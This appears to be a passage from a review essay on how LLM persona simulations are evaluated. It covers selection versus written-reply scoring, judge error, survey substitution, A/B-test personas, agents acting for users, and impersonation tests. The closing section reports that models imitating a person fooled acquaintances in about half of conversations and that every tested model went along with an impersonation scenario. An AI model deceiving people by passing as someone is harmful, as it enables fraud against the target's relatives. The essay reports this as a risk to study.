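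**Asking the target person.** Wu and colleagues' live study shows that researchers can collect verdicts from the target people. Researchers can also use these verdicts to correct a judge. A thousand verdicts would be too many for one person, but a hundred people could each rate ten replies written in their name. These verdicts can also be wrong. Someone may accept a reply because it is wittier than anything she would write, or reject one because it reproduces a habit she doesn't know she has. This method also can't be used for old anonymous posts, because researchers can't ask the people who wrote them.

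A model might learn to predict the person's verdicts instead. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of assistant replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose "neutral". The model received up to eight of one annotator's earlier decisions, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons, and predicted new ones. Its best result was 9.9 points higher than its result without examples. Adding the spoken reasons improved the predictions, but adding records of clicks and reading time often made them worse. Another annotator's examples helped far less, so the model learned something about the individual.

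At the SIGDIAL conference in 2026, He and colleagues reported that a method for predicting an individual annotator's verdicts did no better than always predicting that annotator's most common verdict. On the roughly one-fifth of items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method was right about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for picking one of the three verdicts at random. A personal judge would be most useful on these items. A judge that stands in for a particular person is also a simulation of that person, so researchers would have to test it against the person's own verdicts before using it to score another simulation.

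## The same people tested both ways

TwinVoice tests each model with both protocols on the same items. The model picks the person's real reply from four options, and separately writes a reply. GPT-5 scores the written reply by matching back and on the five-point scale. Du and colleagues tested seven models between June and September 2025. The table gives each model's averages over the microblogs, Telegram messages and novels.

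| Model | Selection | Matching back | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.2% | 47.9% | 2.12 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 71.2% | 48.5% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5% | 45.1% | 2.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8% | 39.4% | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.8% | 38.9% | 1.93 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.5% | 37.4% | 2.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 38.2% | 2.01 |

Sun and colleagues published newer scores in May 2026, but only for selection and on a sample of 100 items. GPT-5.4 scored 64 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 54 to 73. GPT-5-Chat's expected score on a random sample of all the items is about 69 per cent, so it isn't clear whether the newer model is better or worse. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a judge's written criticism, on tasks that included practice items in TwinVoice's multiple-choice format. Its selection score rose from 43 to 61 per cent. They didn't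 test its written replies on TwinVoice, so nobody knows whether its imitations improved too.

### Whether writing is harder

Du and colleagues conclude that writing a reply is harder than selecting one, because each model's two scores for written replies are lower than its selection accuracy. This comparison is meaningless for the five-point scale, where a score of 2.13 is lower than 71.2 because the scale stops at 5. Converting the score to a percentage doesn't help either. 2.13 is 28 per cent of the way from 1 to 5, but if a stranger's reply averaged 1.8 on this scale and the person's own second attempt averaged 3.0, it would be a rather different result from what 28 per cent suggests.

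Matching back can be compared with selection, since both are percentages and both use four options. All seven models average lower on matching back than on selection, and matching back is lower in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and source. The exceptions are GPT-OSS-20B on the novels (43.9 per cent by selection, 48.0 by matching back) and GPT-4o-mini on Telegram (39.2 and 41.3). The Telegram difference could easily be chance, and the one on the novels is borderline. GPT-OSS-20B is also an exception more because it selected poorly than because it wrote well. Its 48.0 on matching back is ordinary, but the other six models selected the right line in at least 60 per cent of the novel items.

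The gap is 7.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 28.3 for Claude. From the worst model to the best, the selection score rises by 30 points and the matching-back score by only 11. The two measures rank the seven models in nearly the same order (the rank correlation is 0.92), so either could be used to choose among them, but selection makes the better models look much further ahead.

There is less agreement about which material is hard. These are averages over the seven models:

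| Source | Selection | Matching back | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblogs | 41.3% | 31.1% | 2.61 |
| Telegram | 60.7% | 47.0% | 1.55 |
| Novels | 70.6% | 48.6% | 1.90 |

Each of the seven models had its lowest selection accuracy and its highest five-point score on the microblogs. As with matching back, this is probably because short, enthusiastic replies are easy to imitate roughly but hard to tell apart.

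### What could produce the gap

GPT-5-Chat's scores of 71.2 and 48.5 per cent may mean that it is better at predicting people than at imitating them, but at least three other things could have raised the first score or lowered the second.

One possibility is that the model wrote a sound reply that differs from the only reference. Dorte wanted the library to open on Sundays, so she might well have written, "Keep the desk, but open it at weekends, when people actually need help." None of the four options in her item mentions opening hours. The judge still has to pick one, and it may not pick Dorte's.

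The judge can also get an easy case wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's replies really are closest to the person's own, and the judge errs on a fifth of all items, choosing evenly among the other three options. The model's score is then

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 / 3 ≈ 51 per cent

Judging errors of this kind lower any score above 25 per cent, because they turn more correct matches into incorrect ones than the reverse. Selection doesn't use a judge, so these errors don't lower its scores.

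Easy distractors would raise the selection score. On the novels, they may also lower the matching-back score. The real line there stands out among machine-written distractors, and the model's own line is machine-written too, so a judge that considers style may find it closer to a distractor than to the original.

The results don't prove that machine-written distractors widened the gap between Claude's selection and matching-back scores. The gap is 16 points on the microblogs, where people wrote the distractors, compared with 32 on Telegram and 37 on the novels, but Claude also had fewer points to lose on the microblogs. If we count only points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, its matching-back score is 43 per cent of its selection score on the microblogs, 47 per cent on Telegram and 44 per cent on the novels. Claude therefore loses about the same proportion whoever wrote the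 distractors.

### Evidence from other tasks

Factual questions help to isolate weak production because they have one right answer, so a model can't fail by giving a different but equally good one. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studied models after pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it. In all four combinations of model and dataset, pruning damaged open answers more than multiple-choice answers. The pruned models could evidently recognise some answers that they couldn't produce. Similarly, a model that has read three of Dorte's posts might know enough about her to rule out three neighbours, but not enough to produce her answer.

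Whether selecting is easier may depend on the options. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write several answers to the same question and then pick the best. They compared the chosen answer with one drawn at random from the same set. Choosing brought no statistically significant improvement in 54 of 56 experiments, which covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 37.1 to 20.2 per cent when it chose. Llama-2-70B was one of the two exceptions, gaining only 3.2 points on the same questions.

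These models are old, and finding no improvement doesn't prove there was none, especially on the task with only 160 items. Choosing also can't help when all of a model's answers are wrong. Still, a TwinVoice item always includes the real reply, alongside three from elsewhere, while in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues all the candidates came from the same model and shared its faults. Selection may therefore be easy largely because of the options offered.

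The way a model is trained also matters. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that companies had further trained as assistants. The test used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 American survey. In one condition, the models answered as interviewees in their own words, without seeing the options, and a judge assigned each answer to an option. In the other, they saw the options and estimated what share of people chose each.

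The table shows the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option for the results to match the real distributions. The percentages are averages over the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

| Model | Error of direct estimates | Error of free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 23.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 27.8 | 24.8 |
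| Olmo 3 7B, assistant | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, assistant | 18.5 | 42.7 |

The assistants' free answers had a larger error than giving every option the same share, which has an error of 27.1. Two of the three assistants made better estimates than their base models, so they had information that their answers as interviewees didn't reflect. Their answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, measured by shared word pairs.

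The judge agreed only moderately with an expert (κ = 0.66), but the same judge also sorted the base models' answers, for which the gap between the two conditions was small. Judge error is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A large gap between knowing and producing seems to appear with assistant training, at least in the Qwen and Olmo families. If so, assistant training could explain part of the gap in TwinVoice, which tested mostly or only assistants. Running base models on TwinVoice would be a good way to check this.

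The result may not carry over to individuals, because Grief-Albert and colleagues measured groups. A model that gives every Republican the same typical answer distorts the group but may still be a reasonable guide to an individual member. For example, Dorte's simulator could lack variety and still predict her opinion correctly.

### When the judge asks a different question

The two protocols can also disagree because they measure different things. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?*, tested ten models both ways on BehaviorChain, a collection of 15,846 actions by 1,001 people from novels and biographies. A model reads a profile of the person, summaries of earlier chapters and the person's actions so far. It then either picks the person's next action from four options or writes its own prediction. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options by identifying which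 trait the real action showed and inventing actions that would show other traits.

GPT-4o also judged the written actions, but by whether each one suited the situation and the person's traits, so a model could get full credit for something the person never did. Even so, nine of the ten models scored lower on written actions than on selection, sometimes far lower. DeepSeek-Chat selected correctly 51.7 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted 15.7 per cent of the actions it wrote. This suggests that comparison with a single reference isn't the only reason written replies score low.

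That is weaker evidence of poor production than it looks, because nobody gave the judge the real actions to see how many it would accept. Characters in novels do surprising things, and a strict judge might reject half of their real actions. Guessing would score 25 per cent on selection, but the equivalent score for production is unknown. A dull action that fits almost anyone might pass far more or less often than 25 per cent of the time.

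The models also rank differently under the two protocols, with a rank correlation of only 0.38. GPT-3.5 moves from eighth place to third, and DeepSeek-Chat from third to seventh. GPT-4o came first at writing, 15 points ahead of the next model, but the judge was a version of GPT-4o, so favouritism may have contributed. On the biographies, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral scored higher for writing than for selecting. Mixtral's result is weak evidence about its writing, because it selected correctly only 20.0 per cent of the time, well below what guessing would give on so many items. Something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered that score, and answers in the wrong format are a likely cause.

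BehaviorChain also shows that a model's earlier mistakes can lower its later accuracy, an effect both kinds of test miss when they start every item from the truth. Normally, each step tells the model what the person really did before. When the researchers instead built each step on the model's own earlier selections, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 52.8 to 42.0 per cent. A simulator that writes several posts in a row for Dorte would also be building on its earlier mistakes.

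### A ceiling and a floor

To find out how much of a low matching-back score is due to the model, researchers can give the same judge other replies and the same options to choose from.

The most useful one is a second genuine reply from the person. Dorte's was "The left one has behaved since Monday. The right one still won't take coins." The judge has to choose which of the four original options this reply most resembles, and would probably choose hers, because it is the only one about whether the machines work. The ceiling, C, is the share of second replies that the judge matches correctly over many people.

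For the floor, F, the judge receives a reply to the same post by a stranger who wrote none of the four options. If M is the model's score, the share of the range that it covers is

Share = (M − F) / (C − F)

Suppose the ceiling turned out to be 70 per cent and the floor 25. These figures are invented, since TwinVoice has neither. GPT-5-Chat's 48.5 per cent would then cover

(48.5 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 23.5 / 45 ≈ 52 per cent

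The model would be about halfway between a stranger and the person herself. Dividing its score by the ceiling would give 69 per cent, which overstates how well the model does, because a stranger would get 36 per cent by the same calculation.

GPT-5-Chat's selection score of 71.2 per cent is 62 per cent of the way from 25 to 100. Measured this way, its selection and writing scores are 10 points apart instead of 23. The gap would be larger if some real replies were so ordinary that no model could pick them out, because the highest achievable selection score would then also be below 100.

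The floor needs measuring because it may differ from the 25 per cent that guessing among four options gives. If the target people are more distinctive than their neighbours, a stranger's reply will match theirs less than a quarter of the time. Machine-written distractors could similarly lower the score of any reply that a model writes. A reply that the model wrote without the person's posts is therefore worth adding. With ordinary human distractors, it should score about as badly as a stranger's. If it scores 40 per cent, the judge is using something other than knowledge of the person to pick the right option.

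A few more inputs separate the explanations further:

| What the judge receives | Invented score | What the difference from the row above reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The original reply in other words | 92% | (8 points below a perfect score) Judge error on easy cases |
| The person's second reply | 70% | Mostly the person's own variation |
| The model's reply | 48.5% | What the model falls short by |
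| A stranger's reply | 25% | What the model gets right about the person |

*Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised AI, checked seven judges with inputs much like the one in the top row. Each judge scored an exact copy of the correct answer, a paraphrase of it, its first sentence alone, and the whole answer with generic padding. The right scores are roughly known in advance, so no target person has to take part. The exact copy should score 5 out of 5, the paraphrase about 5, the first sentence less than 5, and the padded answer 5 if the judge ignores length.

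The steps in the table don't perfectly separate the judge's errors from the person's own variation. A judge that handles paraphrases well may still make more mistakes on replies that are less similar, and those mistakes are counted in the 22 points attributed to the person's variation. A model can also score above the ceiling by always making the person's most common point.

Easy distractors need a separate test because they affect the ceiling and the floor as well as the model's score. The designers could replace Dorte's three neighbours with three people who also distrust the machines, then run everything again. If the selection score dropped from 71 to 55 per cent while the model's written replies still covered about half of their range, easy distractors probably accounted for much of the original selection score.

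To test the model's writing directly, an evaluator could have it write four replies as Dorte and then choose the one most typical of her, as in SELF-[IN]CORRECT. If the judge matched the chosen replies to Dorte's own clearly more often than the rejected ones, this would show that the model can recognise better replies than it usually writes.

Precise estimates require a fair number of people. If we treat the three scores as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the share of 52 per cent runs from about 34 to 70 per cent with 200 people and one item each. With 2,000 people, it runs from about 46 to 58 per cent.

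### A ceiling measured on real people

In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design for conversations instead of single replies. They used recorded video calls between strangers, who each rated afterwards how much they liked the other person on a scale from 1 to 7. For 355 pairs, they built an AI twin of each person from that person's other calls and had the two twins talk. For each person, a language model was given the twins' conversation and a description of that person, and estimated how much that person liked the other. The researchers compared the average of the two estimates with the average of the two people's real ratings.

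The same model also read the real call, which gives the ceiling, and calls by other pairs, which give a floor.

| What the model read | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| The pair's real call | 0.321 |
| The pair's simulated call | 0.277 |
| No call, only the person's description | 0.218 |
| Another pair's real call | 0.090 |
| Another pair's simulated call | −0.038 |

The simulated call covers between 81 and 88 per cent of the range when the floor is another pair's call, depending on whether that other call is real or simulated. It covers only 57 per cent when the floor is the description alone. Another pair's call suits the claim that the simulation contains something about this particular pair, while the description alone suits the claim that holding the conversation was worthwhile.

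The results give some support to the more generous reading. Once Ye and colleagues accounted for questionnaires and for how people had rated earlier partners, the description alone added almost no information (a correlation of 0.014). The simulated call still added some (0.156), and the real call added only slightly more (0.189). But there were only 355 pairs, and the difference between 0.321 and 0.277 has an interval from −0.051 to 0.142, so a simulated call may be as informative as a real one or much less so.

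When asked which of two people liked the other more, the twins were right in only 53 to 54 per cent of pairs, where guessing would get 50. They also rated their partners about 4.4 on average, while people gave 6.0. Less realistic conversation can't be the main reason, because the model did little better at predicting liking when it read what the two people had really said. In TwinVoice the models were better at choosing responses than at writing them, but these twins held fairly lifelike conversations and then misjudged how their owners would have felt about them.

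## What a score says about use outside the test

People cite persona benchmarks in support of four uses: replacing some of the respondents in a study, trying out a product or policy on simulated users, acting on someone's behalf, and passing as someone. A simulation could be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another. A town council trying out a policy might accept a simulation that often gets a resident wrong, but the resident wouldn't want it buying their train tickets.

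| Use | What must be true of the simulation | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing some respondents | It predicts who answers higher or lower than other people | Discriminative: survey questions, scored by correlation across people |
| Testing a product or policy | Simulated users as a group react as real users do | Neither protocol alone: comparison with past experiments, or with real users' conversations |
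| Acting for a person | It makes the choices she would want, in the setting where they count | Discriminative: decisions she really made, plus checks on completed actions |
| Passing as a person | People who know her take its messages for hers | Generative: an indistinguishability test with people who know her |

### Replacing some of the respondents

Suppose a researcher planned to survey 1,000 people, but only 900 answered. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues ask whether digital twins could make up for the missing 100. This depends on what they call statistical substitutability, the extent to which twins' predictions reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid estimate of a particular quantity, such as average support for a policy or the effect of an experiment.

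Let N₀ be the planned number of human answers and n the number actually collected. The twins can replace the missing answers if

Var(estimate from n human answers plus predictions) ≤ Var(estimate from N₀ human answers)

The variance measures how much an estimate would change from one random sample to the next. If the condition holds, the fraction of human answers saved is 1 − n/N₀. Twins may meet the condition for one question and fail it for another, so whether it holds depends on what the model is used for.

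The estimate doesn't count twins as people. It uses an existing method called prediction-powered inference:

Estimate = average human answer + λ × (average prediction for the extra people − average prediction for those who answered)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the predictions count. Say 200 residents of Dorte's town rate their support for the ticket office, and their average is 3.9. Their twins average 3.4, and the twins of 5,000 other residents average 3.5. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3.9 + (3.5 − 3.4) = 4.0. The twins' ratings are half a point too low, but this error cancels out because it affects both groups of twins. The difference between the two groups suggests that the 200 people who answered are slightly less supportive than the rest of the town. This is useful only if unusually supportive residents tend to have unusually supportive twins.

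The possible saving therefore depends on the correlation ρ between people's answers and their twins' predictions. With unlimited predictions and the best possible λ, the variance falls by a share of ρ² at most, so the twins can make up a shortfall only if

ρ² > 1 − n/N₀

Replacing a tenth of the human answers requires a correlation above 0.32, and replacing half requires one above 0.71. On the questions that Ahn and colleagues analysed, even a perfect prediction of the stable part of people's answers would have a correlation of about 0.78, so it could replace at most about 61 per cent of the human answers.

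Wang, Hunt and colleagues applied this to 12 experiments from Toubia and colleagues' survey of 2,058 people, each comparing two conditions. They used the published GPT-4.1-mini predictions that had a normalised accuracy of 0.88. They calculated the correlations within each condition, because a difference that the condition produces in everyone carries no information about individuals.

The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the 12 correlations were below 0.10. In a classic experiment on describing the same choice as a gain or a loss, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins. The twins reproduced the finding, but the correlation was only 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

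The twins' high accuracy for individuals did not reduce the number of people the researchers needed. When the researchers hid a tenth of the human answers, 500 times for each experiment, the twins' predictions never made up for the missing answers. Even with unlimited predictions and the best of the 12 correlations, the researchers would still have needed about 93 per cent of the original number of human answers, and only 90 per cent were available.

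In a smaller study, with 128 answers planned and 114 collected, the experiment with the highest correlation met the requirement in 17.8 per cent of repetitions. The requirement was a correlation of about 0.33 and the true correlation was 0.26, so most of these samples met it by chance. The predictions reduced the variance in those samples by only 2.9 per cent, but making up for the 14 missing answers would have taken a reduction of about 11 per cent.

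A second test gave the twins a better chance, because it used answers that a person's party should help a model predict. The answers came from an earlier study in which 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Wang, Hunt and colleagues tried six models, and GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.222. Qwen3.8-27B gave the largest reduction in variance, 6.9 per cent, which is equivalent to adding about 7 per cent more respondents.

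Even this small gain overstates the benefit. The same model's result ranged from 2.9 to 6.9 per cent, depending on the number of human answers used. The researchers had also set λ using all the human answers, which someone trying to collect fewer of them wouldn't have. When they set λ from 115 answers, using Qwen3.8-27B's predictions made the estimate 17.5 per cent more variable than using no predictions. Part of that increase arose because the extra predictions were for people from a different survey, so it might be smaller within one population.

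The calculations also leave out the cost of creating the twins. Each of the 2,058 people had to answer about 500 questions before researchers could simulate them, so a saving of a few per cent would cover that cost only if researchers reused the twins in many studies. Twins with weak correlations can still help a researcher try out question wordings or choose which experiments to run on people.

### Testing a product or policy on simulated users

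A shop that wants to know which of two banners draws more clicks doesn't need to predict who will click. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of 40 past A/B tests, in which an online shop had shown different designs to different groups of customers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, play 935 personas that were built from anonymised records of shoppers' activity and weren't meant to represent any individual.

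When each persona saw both designs and rated them from 1 to 10, the design with the higher average rating did better in 15 of 20 tests of clicks and 16 of 20 tests of subscriptions. Guessing would get about half right. The 95 per cent interval for accuracy across all 40 tests runs from about 62 to 88 per cent, so the personas probably have some predictive value. But the researchers had left out past tests with no clear result, and they had picked this question format after comparing four on the same 40 tests. Both choices make the result look better than a shop should expect on its next test.

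When the personas saw one design at a time, they were right in only 40 to 45 per cent of tests, even though real customers in an A/B test also see just one design. The format that predicted customers best was the one least like their situation, so a realistic simulation isn't necessarily the most useful one here. Its usefulness has to be judged by its record on past experiments, and a council testing a bus timetable on simulated residents would need a similar record for timetables.

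Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, sets out conditions under which personas can replace people in a more specialised task, comparing methods. Imagine two programs that write advertisements. Each submits an advertisement, receives a score, and uses the score to write a better one. The scores would normally come from a field experiment with real customers. Kang proves that replacing the customers with personas is, from the programs' side, the same as moving the experiment to another population, such as from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold:

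- Each program sees only the aggregate score, and no individual responses or identities.
- The score depends only on the advertisement submitted, and not on which program wrote it.

The first condition matters because a program with access to individual responses could learn to exploit the quirks of particular personas. The second ensures that both programs are given the same test.

These conditions are much weaker than requiring fidelity to individuals, or even to the group, since Kang allows the personas' scores to differ from people's, just as scores in Jakarta would differ from those in New York. Suppose customers prefer plain advertisements but the personas give higher scores to flowery ones. Both conditions can hold, and the program that wins with the personas will still lose with customers. The comparison with Jakarta understates the problem, because an advertisement that does well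 there has at least persuaded real people. The conditions also allow a persona model to favour text in its own style, because style is part of what the program submits.

Kang treats the usefulness of such a test as a separate question, and the answer depends on the number of personas. If two advertisements differ by Δ in their average score and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the number L of personas needed for each advertisement is

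L ≥ (2/κ) × ln(1/δ), where κ = Δ²/(2σ²)

Here δ is the acceptable risk of ranking the two in the wrong order. For a difference of 0.2 points, a standard deviation of 1 and a risk of 5 per cent, κ is 0.02 and the formula gives about 300 personas.

Those 300 personas are enough to show which advertisement the personas prefer, and adding more makes that result more certain but no more likely to be true of customers. Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *TextBO*, rely on the two conditions to compare methods of improving advertisements, but grant that simulated preferences may not reflect real ones. They add that using more personas is enough to make the simulation as useful a benchmark as a field experiment. This holds only for telling submissions apart, and only if the personas' scores differ at all. If κ is 0, no number of personas is large enough. The conditions justify using personas to study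 which method finds high-scoring text fastest, but a company choosing an advertisement needs evidence like that of Benomar and colleagues.

Simulated users of a chat assistant also have to behave like real ones during the conversation, because their behaviour affects whether the assistant succeeds. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators using the same assistant. The simulators were too cooperative: they gave all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of resemblance from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

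One result suggests that training a simulator for one use may not carry over to another. HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size, scored 69.5. HumanLM-opinion is probably a version of Wu and colleagues' simulator, which learned to reproduce individual people's stances in online comments.

An average success rate can also hide errors in opposite directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers made an assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Switching the model that played the customer changed the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and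 Indian English, so a company that tested only with simulated customers could miss problems those speakers would have.

### Acting for a person

An assistant that acts for Dorte has to make choices with consequences. AgentPersonaBench, by Huang and colleagues, tests conduct of this kind, mostly without a judge. Its 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits, which appear only in the profile, and the same errand can take four forms. For a vegan profile, they are:

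- a survey with three questions, each offering two plant dishes and two meat dishes
- a chat in which an assistant keeps suggesting animal products
- an order on a mock restaurant website
- an order in a desktop application

A short program called a deterministic verifier then checks the result. It gives the same verdict every time, and a fluent explanation can't make up for an incorrect order. Programs make 78.5 per cent of the benchmark's checks, and a language model judges the rest, which rely on free text. Picking dishes at random would pass the survey 12.5 per cent of the time, since all three choices have to be right.

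In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, passing 84.7 per cent of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1 per cent. In some failed tasks, the models operated the software correctly but didn't act like the person in the profile. When given the profile of someone who distrusted social media and asked to set up a new device, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the setup but installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps.

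A model that passes an errand in one form may fail it in another. On 140 errands that exist in all four forms, GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0 and 89.3 per cent in each form, but only 64.3 per cent in all four. Chance probably explains some of the difference. When Huang and colleagues ran two other GPT-6 models three times on the same tasks, any two runs gave the same verdict on only 74 to 92 per cent of them, depending on the model and the form. A model that passed an errand as a survey and failed it as a website might therefore have failed the survey on a second try. Either way, a good survey score overstates how reliably a model acts on a trait.

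The profiles are synthetic, but verifiers would work just as well with real people's decisions. Researchers could have several hundred people book a journey on a test website, hide the bookings from the model, and check whether it picks the same train and ticket when given each person's history. They would need the usual comparisons, in which the model gets no history or another person's history. Huang and colleagues suggest a similar future study, in which a model builds a profile from the first part of a conversation and predicts what the person does next.

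Dorte would not want an assistant to match all of her past decisions. If she often forgets to renew her railcard, an accurate simulation would also fail to renew it. An evaluator should therefore also ask her which of the model's choices she would have approved. Average accuracy also counts a disappointing sandwich the same as a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. A fair test would weight errors by how serious they are, let the model refer uncertain choices to her, and count how often it interrupts her.

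### Passing as a person

When strangers try to tell a model's reply from the real person's, they can only judge whether it fits a handful of old posts, while Dorte's brother can compare it with years of conversation. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations on people who knew the target person. Each participant had a short text conversation with either the target person or a model imitating that person, then said whether it was the human or an AI.

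In this early-2025 study, participants mistook the most successful imitation for the real person in a little under half of conversations. They judged the real person to be human in about seven out of ten, so the imitation came closer to the achievable rate than its own rate alone suggests. The models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

The result could also understate how often people would be fooled outside the study. Participants knew that some of their partners were models, and most were computer science students with some experience of AI. A relative who gets an unexpected message has no such warning. Participants did well when they asked about current events or where the person was at that moment. Questions about the news will work less well against a model that can search the web, but asking what the person is doing right now may still expose it.

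The score on this test also measures impersonation risk, because it is the rate at which a system deceives people who know the target. The score doesn't depend on whether the target agreed to the imitation. If Dorte's brother can't tell the system from his sister, a stranger who wants money can use it to deceive him just as well as Dorte can. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested eventually went along with a scenario of this kind. Anyone who reports such a score should treat an increase as a growing danger as well as a technical improvement, and say who can use the system and whether the target consented.

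A personal assistant can provide most of its benefits without passing this test. It can open its messages with "I'm writing on behalf of Dorte" and still buy the right ticket. Its developers can test whether it makes the choices she wants without training it to fool her brother.
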